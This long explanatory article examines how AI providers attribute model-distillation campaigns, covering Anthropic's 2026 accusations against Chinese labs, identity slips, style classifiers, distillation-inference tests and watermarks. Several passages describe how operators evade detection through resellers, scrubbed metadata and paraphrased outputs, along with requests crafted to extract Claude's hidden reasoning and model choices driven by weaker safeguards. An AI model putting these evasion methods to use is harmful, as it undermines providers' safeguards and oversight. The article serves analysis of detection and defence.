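Proxy services exist partly to hide the real customer, yet Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 and seven in September, both times with "high confidence". The evidence it listed in February was network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also mentioned shared payment methods in one case and a rival's product schedule in another. Because Anthropic published only the types of evidence, outsiders can consider how well each type works and how easily a careful operator could avoid leaving it, but they can't check whether Anthropic interpreted the evidence correctly.

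### Network addresses and payments

Every request reaches Claude from a network address, and anyone can look up which organisation owns that address. If an engineer tests a script from the office and the same account then sends 50,000 requests through a proxy server in Singapore, the provider has good reason to suspect that the engineer's employer sent those too.

IP addresses also link accounts to each other. If 300 accounts under different names all connect through the same two servers, one operator probably controls them, but that operator may be a reseller with many customers. Cloud companies are especially hard to identify this way. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, so a request from one of its addresses could come from any of its cloud customers.

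Payment records can link accounts to each other without identifying the company behind them. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it linked to DeepSeek. If one card pays for 40 accounts, that is good evidence that one person or business controls them all, but the provider can rarely tell from the card who that person works for. If the card is stolen, it leads to the victim. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's accounts used virtual cards, which are card numbers issued for online payments and are easy to replace.

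A careful operator can avoid leaving address or payment clues by connecting and paying only through a reseller. This may be why Anthropic also cited request metadata in all three cases in February.

### Metadata that matches staff

Metadata is the information sent with a request apart from the prompt, such as which program sent it. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It didn't say which details matched, but software can send personal ones. Programming assistants, for example, often report the folder they are working in, and on many computers the folder's full name includes the owner's username. If the same username appears on a public coding profile that lists Moonshot as the employer, the provider can link the requests to a person and a company.

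Such a match can be a coincidence, especially in a wide search. If an unrelated account has a one in 100,000 chance of sharing a username with any given employee, comparing 24,000 accounts with 300 employees means 7.2 million comparisons and about 72 false matches. The test is far more reliable if the provider first uses other evidence to group the accounts. If it compares ten senior employees with 300 accounts that already seem to share an operator, the expected number of false matches is only 0.03, and two or more would occur in fewer than one search in 2,000. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic describes matches with several senior people in a campaign of hundreds of accounts, so coincidence is unlikely.

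A correct match can still mislead. The employee may have been using Claude for their own work, as some of xAI's staff reportedly did, or may have left the company without updating their profile. The sender's computer supplies much of the metadata, so someone could also insert a rival's name to frame that company, although that would be an unlikely reason to send 3.4 million requests.

A careful operator would use dedicated machines with no one's name on them and a proxy that forwards only the text. If staff details reached Anthropic through a proxy service, neither Moonshot nor the proxy made much effort to remove them.

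### Timing and reports from other companies

Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap. For example, a developer that collects programming tasks until mid-May and releases a better programming model in June would fit the pattern of distillation. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model, so it could have made a prediction and tested it against the release. It hasn't published the dates or said whether it did so.

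Chinese developers release models so often that a rough match between the end of a campaign and a release is weak evidence of who ran it. If eight developers each released six models a year at random times, a campaign that ended on any given day would have an 84% chance of being followed by at least one release within two weeks. For one particular company, the chance would be about 21%. Timing can therefore support a suspicion based on other evidence, but it is a poor way to find a suspect. An operator can also hide the pattern by collecting data steadily all year.

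Xiaomi, the phone maker that also develops the MiMo models, offered MiMo-V2-Pro free to developers and then extended the offer. Most of Xiaomi's traffic to Claude began as the free period was ending. Because of this timing, Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to gather conversations that it could replay to Claude. But companies often give products away to attract customers, and Xiaomi could have thought of reusing the conversations only later.

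Reports from other companies help confirm an attribution if each company reached its conclusion independently. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a list of addresses labelled "Moonshot" and OpenAI finds them in its own traffic, the two companies agree, but both are relying on Anthropic's label, so an error in the label would mislead both. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared data on distillation since April 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one company's report confirms another's or repeats it. An operator could also prevent comparisons between providers by using a different reseller for each one.

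OpenAI's account of the July campaign against its models is the best published test of Anthropic's claims about Moonshot, because a different company examined different traffic. According to Tom's Hardware, the activity began on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, and ended by 28 July. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) gives a total of more than 15,000 users with related activity. OpenAI linked only a core group to people associated with Moonshot. Some of the other traffic may have been innocent, because security researchers were testing OpenAI's models for a related weakness in early July and later reported it to the company.

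The US agencies' September advisory may also be partly independent of Anthropic's account. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* says the agencies accused six companies of taking billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. Anthropic alone counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in three months, so the agencies don't seem to have copied its figures, though they may have been speaking loosely.

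Addresses, payments and reports from other companies can all point to the wrong laboratory when one reseller serves several. If all three point to Alibaba, they are therefore weaker evidence than three independent clues would be. Metadata is more useful because it can identify a person behind the reseller.

### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic published its September cases on the 10th, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The totals below are Anthropic's, and the daily averages are those totals divided by the number of days.

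| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train Qwen |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Answered some customers with Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Answered some customers with Claude and collected its reasoning |
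| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Had Claude clean reasoning it had already collected and grade answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations to Claude |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax, mainly over data from resellers. Moonshot has denied that it built Kimi K3 through distillation, and China's commerce ministry has called the American government's allegations groundless.

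The totals are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as it had in February. At that pace from May to July, DeepSeek would have reached about 79 million exchanges, more than three times Moonshot's total. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 14 days. They may have been the busiest, or the only ones for which it could tell DeepSeek's requests from those of other customers.

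Anthropic says Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu manipulated their requests to make Claude write out reasoning that it normally hides. Alibaba's requests focused on programming, including operating system kernels, and on long tasks with many steps.

### Alibaba's two totals

Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It gave these figures in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI (The Standard, 2026). The September total is more than five times as large, and the periods they cover overlap by 36 days.

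- June letter: 28.8 million ÷ 45 days = 640,000 a day
- September report: 151 million ÷ 92 days ≈ 1.64 million a day
- If the June count was complete, traffic from 6 June to 31 July: 122 to 151 million, or 2.2 to 2.7 million a day

The range in the last line depends on how many of the 28.8 million exchanges took place in April, which the September total leaves out.

The simplest explanation is that the campaign grew, which would require Alibaba's traffic to have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day for eight weeks. Its highest day was just under 3 million. Software that runs constantly could sustain that average, but Anthropic's bans presumably caused at least a short interruption.

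Anthropic may instead have found more of the campaign after it wrote the letter. If it connected a new group of accounts to Alibaba in July, for example, it could have gone back through its records and added those accounts' earlier traffic. It may also have changed what it counted. The September report accuses Alibaba of using Claude to develop its training systems as well as to collect reasoning, and the larger total may include that work.

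Alibaba's total may also include requests that DeepSeek or Xiaomi sent through shared accounts. If those requests made up a tenth of the 151 million exchanges, the error would exceed DeepSeek's whole total for July.

Growth and a recount probably both contributed to the increase. If the recount was large, the figure senators received in June missed much of the campaign, and Anthropic's other totals may be too low as well. If most of the increase was growth, publicly accusing Alibaba did very little to stop the campaign.

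The letter attributed the campaign to operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, which could mean an employee, a contractor or a subsidiary. The distinction matters because the letter also asked for penalties. According to Uren, it pointed out that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and answers to US investors and regulators. If a contractor broke the rules without Alibaba's permission, that would be a weak reason to punish the whole company.

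### Customers who received Claude's answers

According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers with Claude. In the ten days Anthropic describes, Moonshot relayed about 30,000 requests a day, or an eighth of its average traffic to Claude. Most went to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers using its model inside programming tools made by others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent some of their requests to Opus. This would have given DeepSeek real programming problems along with Claude's solutions, and the customers would have got better answers than they had paid for.

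Relaying users' requests exposes a distiller because it sends the provider text that the distiller didn't write. Anthropic says the requests included footage records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, which a user probably linked to the Chinese military wanted to analyse, and working passwords for a Russian government database. A laboratory writing its own training questions would have no reason to include these. The users presumably thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek, and some may have addressed the model by that name.

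A provider can also tell from a conversation whether anyone read its model's reply. If Claude suggests a change to a file and the next message complains that the change broke the program, somebody must have received Claude's answer and tried it. If a company replays an old conversation to Claude, the earlier replies come from the company's own model, and nobody reacts to Claude's. Anthropic may have used this difference when it concluded that Xiaomi, unlike Moonshot, had saved Claude's replies without showing them to customers.

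Many of the relayed requests came through third-party routing services, so the service could have swapped the models. But resellers usually substitute a cheaper model, and Claude would normally be the more expensive one. A seller with stolen Claude accounts might still substitute Claude, but would be unlikely to build the system that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for saving and processing the exchanges.

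Customers could have tested part of this claim themselves. Moonshot lets anyone download its main models, so a customer could have run one on rented computers and compared its answers with those from Moonshot's paid service. If the answers had differed noticeably for ten days, that would have been evidence from outside Anthropic. The relaying also complicates other evidence, since a user who saw "Kimi" introduce itself as Claude at the time may have been talking to Claude.

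### How a provider could know about the training

A provider can find out how a customer uses its model's replies if the customer asks the model for help with that work. A programming assistant that runs on Claude sends the files it reads to Anthropic, so an engineer who asks it to fix a training script sends Anthropic the script and its error messages. The script may name the folder of saved replies and the model that will be trained on them. If Birch's engineers had asked Alder's model for this kind of help, Alder would have had the proof it lacked.

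Even then, the provider has to connect that script to a product. A company may prepare data and never use it, and most training runs are experiments that never lead to a release. Anthropic could see more of this process in some of the September cases than in others.

The SenseTime case went furthest, since the company allegedly used Claude to run its training. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning the company had already taken from Claude. Anthropic could presumably have compared this text with its own saved copies of Claude's replies, and a match of several hundred words could hardly be an accident. Such a match would show that Zhipu had kept the replies and was preparing them for some use. Anthropic says only that Zhipu "likely" used such outputs throughout its training, a level of confidence that seems about right for this kind of evidence.

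Xiaomi had Claude rebuild the programming environments in which its users' conversations had taken place, turn long conversations into cleaner examples, and write both sides of invented conversations. It's hard to think of a reason to do all this other than to train or test a model. But Anthropic doesn't say it saw a training run.

Anthropic's claim that Alibaba trained three versions of Qwen on Claude's reasoning may rest on similar evidence. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help develop training environments and research model designs, so Anthropic may have seen files that mention those versions, but it published none. The 151 million exchanges date from May to July, so Alibaba could not have used them to train any version it released before May. Anthropic doesn't say which exchanges were used to train which model.

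Zhipu's use of Claude also exposed its use of another company's model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers created hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws, then had another American laboratory's best model solve them. Anthropic couldn't see those requests, but it could see Claude Opus 4.6 grading the answers. Anthropic also says that Zhipu employees had first tried its newer Fable model, and had switched "expressly because" they thought the safeguards on Opus 4.6 and the other laboratory's model were weaker. Anthropic probably knew their reasons because they had written them where Claude could read them.

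Providers can also learn about training without logs. The evidence in a Reuters review of Chinese documents, which The Straits Times published, included academic papers, patents and job advertisements. These documents are good evidence because the companies and universities wrote them, but they mostly describe work that nobody was trying to hide.

People may also tell reporters what they know. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* names the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, and describes the sources as people with direct knowledge. How much their claim shows depends on where they work, since someone at OpenAI would know directly about the requests but would have to infer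 the training, whereas an engineer at DeepSeek could have seen it. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published logs, account records or training data to support the claim.

### How much depended on carelessness

Six of the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September gave it more evidence than they needed to. Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime allegedly used Claude for parts of their own development work, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent Claude their customers' private information. Anthropic's September case against the seventh company, MiniMax, rests on who owned a reseller and which models the reseller sold.

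The companies could have avoided all of this. Each makes models that can write code, and any of them could have told its engineers to use those models for any work connected with distillation. The engineers would have lost some quality and speed, which is presumably why they used Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek could also have kept their customers out of the distillation, but they would have lost a supply of real problems.

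Large teams find it difficult to avoid every mistake that would identify their company. Suppose 50 engineers work on a campaign for six months, and each has a 1% chance per month of making such a mistake, for example by logging in from a personal account. The chance of at least one mistake is about 95%, compared with about 26% for five engineers. A small team that bought all its data from a reseller could reasonably hope never to make one.

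Anthropic said publicly in February that it had matched metadata to staff profiles, so Moonshot had a warning. Seven months later, Anthropic could still attribute over 23 million more exchanges to the company. Either Moonshot hadn't fixed its mistakes or Anthropic had other ways of recognising it. This is mildly encouraging for detecting hidden training, but Moonshot had little to fear from exposure at the time, since Anthropic already didn't sell to Chinese companies. A company that faced sanctions would probably be more careful.

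The named companies are also a biased sample, because operators who make no mistakes don't get named. Google didn't say who was behind the campaign against Gemini, and OpenAI could link only part of its July campaign to Moonshot. Anthropic hasn't said how many campaigns it noticed but couldn't attribute.

Better defences may also make attribution harder, because operators who lose their accounts quickly have much less time to reveal who they are. Anthropic learned a good deal about MiniMax by following its campaign through to the model's release. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic often bans the accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) attributes a sharp drop in the data that distillers collect to new methods.

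## Identity slips and writing style as evidence of training

The evidence in the tracing cases is on providers' servers, and a careful operator leaves little of it. The finished model is easier to examine because anyone can query it, or download and run it if its weights are open. If the developer trained it on a rival's outputs, its own outputs may show traces of the rival's model. The best-known trace is an identity slip, in which a model's output identifies it as another company's model.

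### DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT

Within days of DeepSeek V3's release in December 2024, users were posting replies that identified the model as ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* reports that AI researcher Lucas Beyer got that answer in five of eight tries. TechCrunch reproduced the slip in its own tests, in an article EMEA Tribune carried as *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*. In those tests, V3 gave its identity as a version of GPT-4, and when the reporters asked about DeepSeek's API, it gave instructions for OpenAI's.

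The model's answer changed with the wording of the question. In *DeepSeek v3*, Willison (2024) first asked "what model are you?" and got an answer about "OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture". He then asked "what deepseek model are you?" and got the right name, but the question already included most of that name.

The slip was real, and several people found it independently. But it could have come from the web pages that DeepSeek later blamed for contaminating V3's training data. If those pages included tutorials for OpenAI's API, they would also explain the misplaced instructions.

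### American models slip too

An identity slip does not prove distillation, since models from several American companies have identified themselves as Chinese models. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a survey of 190 models. The team asked each model eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages and five times each, for 320 answers per model. They left out the system prompt, the standing instructions in which a company usually tells a model its name.

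About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers. A model that gives a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers.

The table lists the slips by well-known American models. It draws on that survey, an earlier one of 102 models called *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a blog post by the coding-tool company Kilo, and *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which collected examples from users.

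| Model | Whose model it claimed to be | Language | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard and Gemini Pro | Baidu's | Chinese | Users' reports, which Li and colleagues list |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI's or DeepSeek's | Chinese | The earlier survey got one name on one prompt and the other on another |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Alibaba's | Chinese | Kilo discusses the claim to be Qwen; the larger survey found slips in Chinese only |
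| An OpenAI model | Anthropic's | Chinese | One published answer |
| A Google model | OpenAI's | Japanese, English | Two published answers |

The Claude slips are the best supported. The larger survey repeated its questions to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's own API and found roughly the same rates as through a reseller, so a reseller secretly swapping models can't explain them. Opus 4.8 slipped significantly more often through Google's cloud, which suggests the way a company serves a model also affects the rate.

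Kilo points out that nobody has compared the two models' probabilities or parameters to support the idea that Anthropic distilled Qwen, and that neither company has commented. A more ordinary explanation is that much of the AI-written Chinese text on the web presumably comes from Chinese models, so a model's Chinese training data would often include assistants introducing themselves as Qwen or DeepSeek. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models show the reverse pattern. They often misidentify themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, probably because Alibaba trained them on their name mostly in Chinese.

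This explanation for Claude might also apply to Kimi, but Kimi's slips are much more frequent and they are consistent. Kimi K2.5 had a slip rate of 39% in the earlier survey, and when K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1, by contrast, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but claimed more than a dozen different identities, which suggests it has no settled name.

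A consistent slip is decent evidence that a model's training data held a lot of text from one teacher, but it doesn't show how the text got there. The OLMo models identify themselves as ChatGPT about as consistently as Kimi identifies itself as Claude. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, which includes text written by OpenAI's models. Several such datasets are free to download, so two companies' models can pick up the same teacher's habits without either company having queried it.

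### What researchers have found about the causes

In November 2024, Li and colleagues published what they call the first systematic study of models misstating their identity. They put 77 questions to 27 models, and seven misidentified themselves. To find out why, they compared how often the models used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech when answering the same questions. Versions of the same model used them at similar rates, while each model that had misidentified itself showed a distinct pattern. The team concluded that the false identities were hallucinated and that no company had copied another's model.

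That conclusion is too broad. The comparison would catch a company that put its own name on somebody else's model, but a student model that learned from a teacher's answers for part of its training would probably still have its own profile. Li and colleagues also assumed that the developers were acting in good faith, and said they weren't looking for developers who passed off another provider's API as their own work.

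*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models misidentified their developer. OpenAI was the most common false answer, given by five models, while DeepSeek and Anthropic were each named by four. The models came from developers in several countries, including Mistral in France and Baidu in China. One was from TNG, a German company that openly builds models out of DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek was a reasonable answer for its model.

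In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked models indirectly who made them, because developers often train their models to answer the direct question correctly. One prompt describes a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now and asks the model to finish the sentence "This creation was developed by". If the reply was vague, an AI agent followed up to three times, more directly each time, and a second AI system judged the conversation. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate of the 16 models, plainly naming the wrong maker in 82% of conversations. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 were at or near zero.

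Krishna and Jain acknowledge that a story-based prompt encourages the model to invent things, and that they couldn't separate invention from leakage. They also found that their AI judge was inconsistent in classifying wrong answers as direct claims or hints, and they call the results correlative.

Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least in part. If Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the versions he meant, its score shows that a model can be distilled and still hardly ever make identity slips.

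### How much a slip should count

An accuser needs to know how much more often distilled models slip than models that picked up the same text by accident. Suppose that 60% of the models deliberately trained on ChatGPT's outputs call themselves ChatGPT at some point, and that 30% of merely contaminated models do. (Both numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing a slip:

odds of distillation after the slip = odds before × (60% ÷ 30%) = odds before × 2

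If an observer thought there was a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a company had distilled ChatGPT, the slip raises that to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). The observer should be more suspicious but still think that the company probably didn't do it.

More screenshots of the same model's identity slip add little evidence of distillation, because the model went through training once and every screenshot has the same cause, whether that was distillation or something else. Doubling the odds of distillation for each of ten screenshots would wrongly treat them as independent evidence and make the case appear more than a thousand times stronger. The screenshots do show that the slip is real and perhaps how often it happens.

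Identity slips can be stronger evidence when a model keeps naming a single teacher. If 40% of distilled models and only 5% of contaminated ones did this, seeing it would multiply the odds of distillation by eight and raise the same observer's estimate from 25% to about 73%. This is the best argument for taking Kimi's slips seriously.

Nobody has measured how often secretly distilled models make identity slips compared with other models. This would be hard to do, since researchers would need a good number of commercial models whose makers had told the truth about their training data. Secretly distilled models could even slip less often, because their makers have the most reason to remove the teacher's name from the data. If only 10% of them slipped, against 30% of models from careless but honest companies, a slip would be evidence against secret distillation.

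### Slips that disappear

Identity slips are easy to remove. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* observed that a distiller could replace the word "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. A company that notices the problem later can add a few training examples of the right answer or put the model's name in the system prompt.

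Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, is an early example. Its answers to users named OpenAI as its developer and referred them to OpenAI's website for API details. iFlytek denied copying and blamed training data that many companies share. When Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same stock sentence naming iFlytek. They could not tell from this correction whether iFlytek's explanation was true.

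Kimi K3's identity slip lasted only a few days. When a team tested the model on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot presented it, it called itself Claude in four of ten replies with no system prompt. When the team repeated the test on 20 July, it called itself Kimi in all ten. The team suspects that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

Newer versions also make fewer identity slips. In Krishna and Jain's tests, the slip rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Anthropic claims that Alibaba trained both Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 on Claude's reasoning. If so, Qwen's slip rate fell by about four-fifths while the distillation continued. Otherwise, Qwen3.5-Plus's 74% rate was poor evidence of distillation.

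In Ryan Greenblatt's study of K3, as the same LessWrong post summarises it, most of the slips came from one way of phrasing the question. Greenblatt also wrote the opening words of K3's reply and let the model continue. K3 then produced exact version labels for Claude models, with dates, which Claude itself doesn't give when asked what it is. These labels are more specific than a name, but programmers write them into any software that calls Claude, so K3 could have learned them from public code or from saved API traffic.

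### Writing style

A model's style is harder to remove than its name because it is spread through everything the model writes. To build a stylistic classifier, developers collect thousands of texts from several known models and train a program to predict which model wrote each text, using features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. They then run the classifier on text from the suspect model and see which source it predicts.

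Copyleaks (2025), which sells AI-detection software, announced in March that 74.2% of the texts it had collected from DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's style. It had trained three classifiers on texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and assigned a text to one of these families only if all three classifiers agreed. Copyleaks claims that 99.88% of these assignments were correct and that the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The company had a commercial interest in a striking result, and it linked the finding to Nvidia's $593 billion single-day loss of market value.

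With an error rate that low, the resemblance is unlikely to be due to chance. But 74.2% is the share of R1's texts that looked like OpenAI's, not the share of its training data that came from OpenAI or the probability that DeepSeek distilled anything. What DeepSeek admitted about V3's web data, which R1 also depends on, would explain a good deal of resemblance.

Copyleaks' comparison case, Microsoft's Phi-4, further weakens its interpretation. The classifiers disagreed about 99.3% of Phi-4's texts, which Copyleaks took as confirmation that Microsoft had trained the model independently. Yet Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 calls GPT-4 its teacher model and describes heavy use of synthetic training text, so the method missed a publicly documented teacher. The Phi-4 result suggests that style comparison can't rule out distillation any more than it can prove it.

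Style can also point to a company other than the one the model names. The team that found K3 calling itself Claude counted some of the writing habits in K3's replies to a set of questions that encouraged models to lie.

| Share of replies containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
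| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

Moonshot's K3 claimed to be Claude but punctuated like GPT-5.2. The punctuation comparison is weak evidence, because the team picked the habits by hand and calls the analysis exploratory. Greenblatt also found K3's hidden reasoning closer in style to OpenAI's models. Moonshot may have trained K3 on text from several models, on purpose or not, and a test that looks for a single teacher model will give confusing results in that case.

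K3 also resembled Claude in its honesty and caution, but so did GPT-5.2. Developers in many countries now train assistants to have much the same polite and careful character, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared source.

Newer academic methods try to avoid false alarms. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) presents DistillTrace, a test for models that take images as well as text. It relies on the fact that a teacher model tends to assign high probability to text its student writes. The teacher also assigns high probability to easy answers and common phrases, so the test compares the suspect with reference models given the same questions. This removes a false alarm only if the reference models have absorbed about as much of the teacher's public text as the suspect has.

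### Distillation inference, step by step

*Poster*, a short preliminary study by Chen and Du (2026), comes closest to a result that an accuser could defend. The task, which they call distillation inference, is to decide whether a suspect model learned from a particular teacher. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspects all started from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. The test used 500 questions and the teacher's reasoning on each.

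1. **Train comparison models.** Chen and Du trained 50 copies of the small model on the teacher's reasoning traces and 50 more on reference answers that did not come from the teacher. Each copy saw a random half of the questions. In everything else the two groups had the same training.
2. **Score every model.** They fed each model the teacher's reasoning one token at a time and measured how well it predicted the next token. A model that has trained on the teacher's traces tends to find them less surprising. They then scored the suspect the same way.
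3. **Combine the evidence.** For each question, they worked out whether the suspect's score was more typical of the first group or of the second, expressed this as a logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, and added up the results for all 500 questions.
4. **Turn the total into a p-value.** The p-value estimates how often a model that never saw the teacher's traces would score at least as high as the suspect:

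p = (1 + number of independent comparison models scoring at least as high) ÷ (number of independent comparison models + 1)

If none of the 50 independent models matches the suspect, p is 1 ÷ 51, or just under 2%. If three of them do, it is 4 ÷ 51, or about 8%.

The method works because it combines scores from many questions. On a single question, a distilled model outscored an independent one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Over all 500 questions, the two groups' scores didn't overlap. At a 2% significance level, the test identified every distilled model and flagged no independent ones.

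This is far better evidence than the invented slip. If a test flags all distilled models and 2% of the others, a positive result multiplies the odds that a model was distilled by 50. The observer who began at 25% would end at about 94%, provided that the laboratory result held outside the laboratory.

It's doubtful that Chen and Du's method would work on commercial models. They tested it with one small teacher and one small student, and the suspect models went through exactly the same training procedure as the comparison models. A commercial developer mixes a teacher's outputs with trillions of words of other text and doesn't publish how it trained the model. Training a hundred comparison models is cheap when they are that small, but would be prohibitively expensive for something like Kimi K3.

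The independent group also makes the test easier than a real dispute would be. Those models learned from reference answers, so the experiment separates students trained on the teacher's reasoning from students trained on none of it. It doesn't include a student trained on a third company's reasoning, or one trained on a public dataset that contained some of the teacher's traces. An accused company would offer those explanations, and an auditor would need a group of comparison models for each.

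The test also assumes that the questions come from the suspect's own training data. Chen and Du suggest that the provider could take them from its logs of the suspect's queries, so an outsider can't run this version without the provider's help. A positive result would support the provider's attribution of the accounts to the suspect as well as the claim about training, because the model of a wrongly identified company would never have trained on those questions and would probably pass.

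A distiller can make its training harder to detect by paraphrasing the reasoning text first. When Chen and Du trained suspect models on paraphrased reasoning, the scores fell, and they fell further when a different company's model did the paraphrasing. The test still identified all of these suspect models at a 5% level, and training the comparison models on paraphrased text restored a clear gap. But an auditor in a real case wouldn't know how the suspect's developer had rewritten the text.

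A 2% error rate is also high if accusers test many models. A provider that checked models from 50 innocent companies would expect to accuse one. A p-value of one in a thousand would require at least 999 independent comparison models. A provider that had planted a secret pattern in its replies beforehand could do without most of these, because it could calculate the chance of a false match directly.

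## Watermarks and planted outputs

A provider can put something distinctive into its model's replies and later look for it in other companies' models. The best-studied method is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers can't notice and only someone with a secret key can detect. Providers can also plant odd phrases or habits for a student model to copy, or give suspected distillers replies that make poor training data.

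### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do equally well. Before each step, the watermarking software feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a function that picks a fixed share *g* of the vocabulary as "green" tokens. The software slightly raises the probability of these tokens, so the model chooses them a little more often. The green list changes at every step. For example, "hot" might be green and "warm" not after "the soup was", and the reverse might be true after "the bath was".

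Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. Text from other sources should contain them at about the rate *g*, because its authors didn't know which tokens were green. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − gT) / √(T·g·(1−g))

Here *G* is the number of green tokens among the *T* tokens tested, and *gT* is the number to expect by chance. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose *g* is 0.25 and a provider finds 2,700 green tokens among 10,000:

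- Green tokens expected by chance: 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500
- Standard deviation: √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 43.3
- z = (2,700 − 2,500) ÷ 43.3 ≈ 4.6

Text from an innocent company's model would score this high by chance about twice in a million tests. If a provider tested 50 innocent companies' models at this threshold, the chance of wrongly accusing at least one would be about one in 10,000. A shorter text gives much weaker evidence. If 27% of only 1,000 tokens were green, z would be about 1.5, and a score at least that high occurs by chance about once in 14 tests.

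These probabilities hold only if the provider chose its key before looking at the suspect's text. A provider that tried a million keys afterwards would expect to find one or two that matched. To convince outsiders, it would need to show when it chose the key, perhaps by leaving a sealed copy with an auditor.

### How students inherit the pattern

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student model can pick up a watermark from its training data, a property they called radioactivity. If Alder had watermarked its replies before Birch collected them, a Birch model trained on those replies would slightly favour the tokens that Alder's key marks as green. Birch could not tell which tokens those were.

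The team had one Llama model write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs with a green-list watermark. They then trained an older Llama model on mixtures containing 0% to 100% watermarked text. The table gives the smallest share of watermarked training text that they could detect with confidence.

| What the teacher's owner knows | Owner can run the student on its own computers | Owner can only read the student's replies |
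|---|---|---|
| Which replies the student's developer received | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Nothing about the training text | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) | About 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

The bottom row is more realistic, since the provider can't be sure which replies a company received if the company bought them through resellers. If the student has open weights, the provider can feed it watermarked text and check at each point whether it predicts a green token next. Without the weights, the provider has to prompt the student and count green tokens in its answers, which took the equivalent of about 10,000 queries.

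The tester must count each sequence of words only once. If a model writes "in other words" 400 times, whether "words" is green after "in other" is still decided by one random draw. The tester must also skip any sequence that already appeared in the prompt, because the prompts carry the watermark too, and a student that merely repeated them would seem to have been trained on watermarked text. When Sander and colleagues counted each sequence once but didn't skip those from the prompt, their test on a student's replies gave models that hadn't been trained on watermarked text an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

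### Watermark basins

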